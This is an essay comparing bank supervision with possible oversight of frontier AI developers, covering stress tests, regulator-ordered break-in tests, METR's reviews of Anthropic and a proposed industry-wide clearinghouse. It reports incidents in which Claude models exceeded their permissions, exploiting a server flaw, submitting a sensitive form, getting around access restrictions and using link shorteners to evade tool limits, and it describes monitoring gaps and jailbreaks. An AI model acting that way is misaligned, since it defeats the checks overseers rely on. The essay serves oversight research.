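In a stress test, a regulator imagines an economic crisis and calculates whether banks would survive it. In the Federal Reserve's 2025 scenario, unemployment reached 10 percent and house prices fell by about a third. The 22 large banks in the test would have lost about $550 billion, but their combined capital ratio would have stayed above 11 percent.

A bank stress test works because every loss is subtracted from the same pool of capital. An examiner could ask what would happen if a spy joined an AI developer's security team during the week of a release, but the developer has no equivalent pool from which to subtract the damage.

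Stress tests would work better for parts of a company with a measurable capacity. Suppose a developer's staff can review 350 alerts a day and its monitor raises 300. If a new model caused the monitor to raise 900, the backlog would grow by 550 alerts a day. An examiner could make the company show in advance how it would hire reviewers or restrict the model.

A stress test covers only the disasters that its designers think of. In the Federal Reserve's main 2022 scenario, short-term interest rates stayed near zero, so the test would not have exposed Silicon Valley Bank's vulnerability to rising rates even if the bank had taken part. People have had much less practice imagining how an AI company could fail than how a bank could.

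### Attacks that a regulator orders

British financial authorities have used a program called CBEST since 2014 to find out whether important firms can withstand a realistic cyberattack. The regulator and the firm first agree on which services matter most. A specialist company then studies who would want to attack those services and how, and testers try the same methods on the firm's live systems. Only a few people at the firm know about the test, so the security staff respond as they would to a real attack. Afterward, the firm and the regulator agree on a plan to fix any weaknesses the test found.

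The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Since January 2025, EU law has required financial firms that the authorities select to undergo such a test at least every three years. Part 500 requires firms to arrange their own break-in tests, but DFS, unlike a CBEST regulator, does not help plan them.

Of the three methods, this one transfers best to AI companies. The result is whether the testers managed to copy the model's weights, which is useful to know even if people disagree about the probability of a catastrophe. The test also checks the protections that would matter if a model turned out to be more dangerous than expected.

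Testing whether an evaluation environment can reach the internet might have prevented some of this year's incidents. In the four break-ins that Anthropic reported, its evaluation partner had built a simulated network, and Claude's instructions said that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it access. A tester could have found the mistake by trying to open an outside website from that environment before any model used the environment.

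A test attack ordered by a regulator can do real harm. In the British test, Mythos 5 affected real people and organizations because the institute had connected it to the live internet. A regulator could have human testers attack a developer's live systems, and use a model as the attacker only on a sealed copy of those systems. Testing every three years would be much too infrequent for an AI company, but testers could repeat small parts of the exercise after each major change.

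If testers fail to break in, that shows only that they couldn't do it in the time they had, and a foreign intelligence service may have better testers. Break-in tests also reveal little about a model's aims. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed the summer's incidents partly on poor operational security, which testers could have found. It also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, faults that can be found only by studying how the models behave.

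### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's review of October 20 is the closest thing so far to an examiner's report on a frontier developer. It assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) was low as of July.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and the reviewers called it "relatively lightweight". They had less contact with the company than METR had for a 2025 review, when METR followed up on Anthropic's arguments and received further private evidence in writing and in conversation. A bank examiner would have inspected files and questioned managers as well as reading the report.

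Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models had limited abilities and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. The first reason will weaken as models become more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Examples that appeared only in the internal version of the report persuaded Jurkovic and colleagues that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version could not have reached the same view. New York will receive only summaries of such assessments, so DIGIT could be misled in the same way.

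Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR changed none of its conclusions before publication. A bank examiner could have issued a finding about weak monitoring and set a deadline for fixing it, but METR could only publish its opinion.

On October 15 Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its systems as its own risk team, along with company hardware and office space. It also gave up its veto over their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Dario Amodei has compared such evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges answers that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have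 strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

METR's blunt reviews are evidence against the suspicion that it protects Anthropic, but they don't give it any authority over the company. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could only complain publicly.

Anthropic shared extensive private data with METR for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the public version. It did this to protect confidential information that could speed up its competitors. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

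Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Companies could then copy one another's safety methods, outside scientists could help develop standards, and the public could tell which evaluators do good work and which go easy on companies. She thinks it is too early to speak of "verifying" safety claims, because companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove.

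Bank examiners, by contrast, keep nearly everything confidential. A government examiner of AI companies could act on secret evidence, which METR cannot do. But the science of AI risk is so new that an agency would need outsiders to correct its mistakes. So that they can, it could publish its methods and describe everything it withheld, as METR did.

### The records behind an incident

On October 9 Anthropic described further cases in which Claude took unintended actions during evaluations and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds. Some of the cases involved websites run by American government agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, briefed the White House, and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

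An examiner would want the records that show what happened in each kind of case.

| What Claude did | Records to request | What an examiner could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw | The task instructions, every command and the server's replies | Whether anyone had authorized Claude to use that server |
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | The form's contents and any request for human approval | Whether a person could have stopped it |
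| Got around a token or fee that restricted access to data | Each refusal Claude met, and what it did next | How often it keeps going after a refusal |
| Used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for opening web pages | Blocked requests and the final address behind each short link | Whether the tool checks the final address |

For each alert, the examiner would also ask when it went off, who read it, and when the company told the affected organization. The fourth break-in happened in January and was discovered in August. That seven-month delay is a better sign of weak monitoring than the number of incidents.

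The records may be incomplete. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists, among the August report's disclosures, an instance of unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources that nobody was monitoring. The examiner should therefore begin by listing every place where a model can act, and then check which places produce logs.

The number of transcripts would be a problem for an examiner. After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. An examiner could repeat part of the search with another company's model, and could read a random sample of the 98 percent of transcripts that the first scan did not pick out.

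Examiners would also need to grade what they found. In a June progress report, METR (2026) charted incidents by how deceptive the agent was and how far it knowingly went beyond what the user intended. An agent opening a blocked web page and an agent hiding a break-in would each count as one incident in a simple tally, but they would be far apart on METR's chart.

### Twelve months is a long time

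An examiner on the OCC's cycle of 12 to 18 months who finished a visit to Anthropic at the end of January 2026 would have missed five models. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on February 5 and announced Mythos Preview on April 7. By July 15 it had Mythos 5 and an internal model, called Model 2, that was slightly more capable overall. Opus 5 came out after that.

Even a faster review can be out of date. Anthropic's August report covered models as of July 15, and METR's review of the report's misalignment section appeared 14 weeks after that date.

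Staff may use a model for months before its release, so an examination at release would come too late to cover that use. METR considers periodic reviews of a whole company more promising. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which it assessed the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month.

A supervisor could reserve the yearly examination for things that change slowly, such as who may approve a release. It could start a shorter review whenever a developer gave its staff a more capable model or let an existing model do more without human approval. It would need to monitor logs and alerts all year.

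### Watching the whole industry

Before 2008, many banks held similar mortgage securities, so losses that looked manageable at each bank hit them all at once. Regulators now also look for dangers building up across the financial system, a practice they call macroprudential oversight.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a reporting scheme for the models that AI companies use internally. Companies and outside testers would report dangerous abilities, security failures and signs of lost control to a government clearinghouse, which would pass each report to a team of specialists. The scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot.

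The clearinghouse would look for patterns that no single company could see. Warning signs would include the same jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards, working on models from two or more companies within one reporting period, or several companies crossing a dangerous-capability threshold at about the same time. The clearinghouse would also track the suppliers and tools the companies have in common, such as cloud providers and test suites. One evaluation partner built the environments in all four of Anthropic's break-ins, so a clearinghouse could have warned any other developer that used that partner.

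Mehta also wants a formula to determine how strictly each company must control a model. The main score multiplies the computing power used in training by two ratings between 0 and 1, one for the model's autonomy and one for its reach, meaning how many people and systems it could affect.

Mehta's example is a research agent trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. The best estimates of its autonomy and reach are 0.70 and 0.15, which give a score of 3.15 × 10^25. But the company has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so the regulator uses the top of each plausible range, 0.85 and 0.25. This raises the score to about 6.4 × 10^25, above the illustrative trigger of 5 × 10^25 for the strictest tier.

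A model in that tier would need at least 1,000 weighted hours of attempts to break its safeguards. The agent has had 1,680 hours, but tests by the company's own staff and by outsiders with limited access count for less, so the weighted total is 588. It also scores 0.62 for how consistently it behaves safely under pressure, below the minimum of 0.75. The regulator would then isolate the agent from most networks, stop it from writing to the company's software pipeline, bar the company from giving it more users or tools, and require an independent evaluation.

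The weighting would give companies a reason to give testers more access. In the example, the agent is 412 weighted hours short. Fully independent testers could make up the shortfall in 412 hours with complete access to the model, but would need 1,030 hours through the restricted connection that the government testers have.

Mehta stresses that all these trigger levels are placeholders. The main score has a more basic flaw, because it rates autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and widely used models in the industry. If a rival built a system 40 percent more autonomous than the current leader, the agent's upper figure for autonomy would fall from 0.85 to about 0.61, and its score to about 4.6 × 10^25. The agent would leave the strictest tier without having become any safer. If every company's models became more autonomous together, the scores could stay the same, even though this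 is the kind of buildup the system should catch. A fixed scale for autonomy would avoid this.

Mehta would also tighten requirements for all developers when an index of the industry's scores and test results shows AI abilities advancing unusually fast. Bank regulators do something similar when lending grows much faster than the economy. The index would be public and officials would have to respond to it, but they would still decide whether to tighten requirements.

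Companies would have reasons to manipulate the numbers, just as banks chose favorable assumptions for their own risk models. Mehta suggests using standard tables to assign the scores, and publishing each company's own figure beside the standard one. He also admits that ratios and tiers could give false assurance, because nobody can audit a model's abilities the way an accountant audits a balance sheet.

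The warnings about shared weaknesses depend much less on these formulas. If a jailbreak works on two companies' models, the clearinghouse can tell the other companies that day, before anyone has agreed on how to score autonomy.
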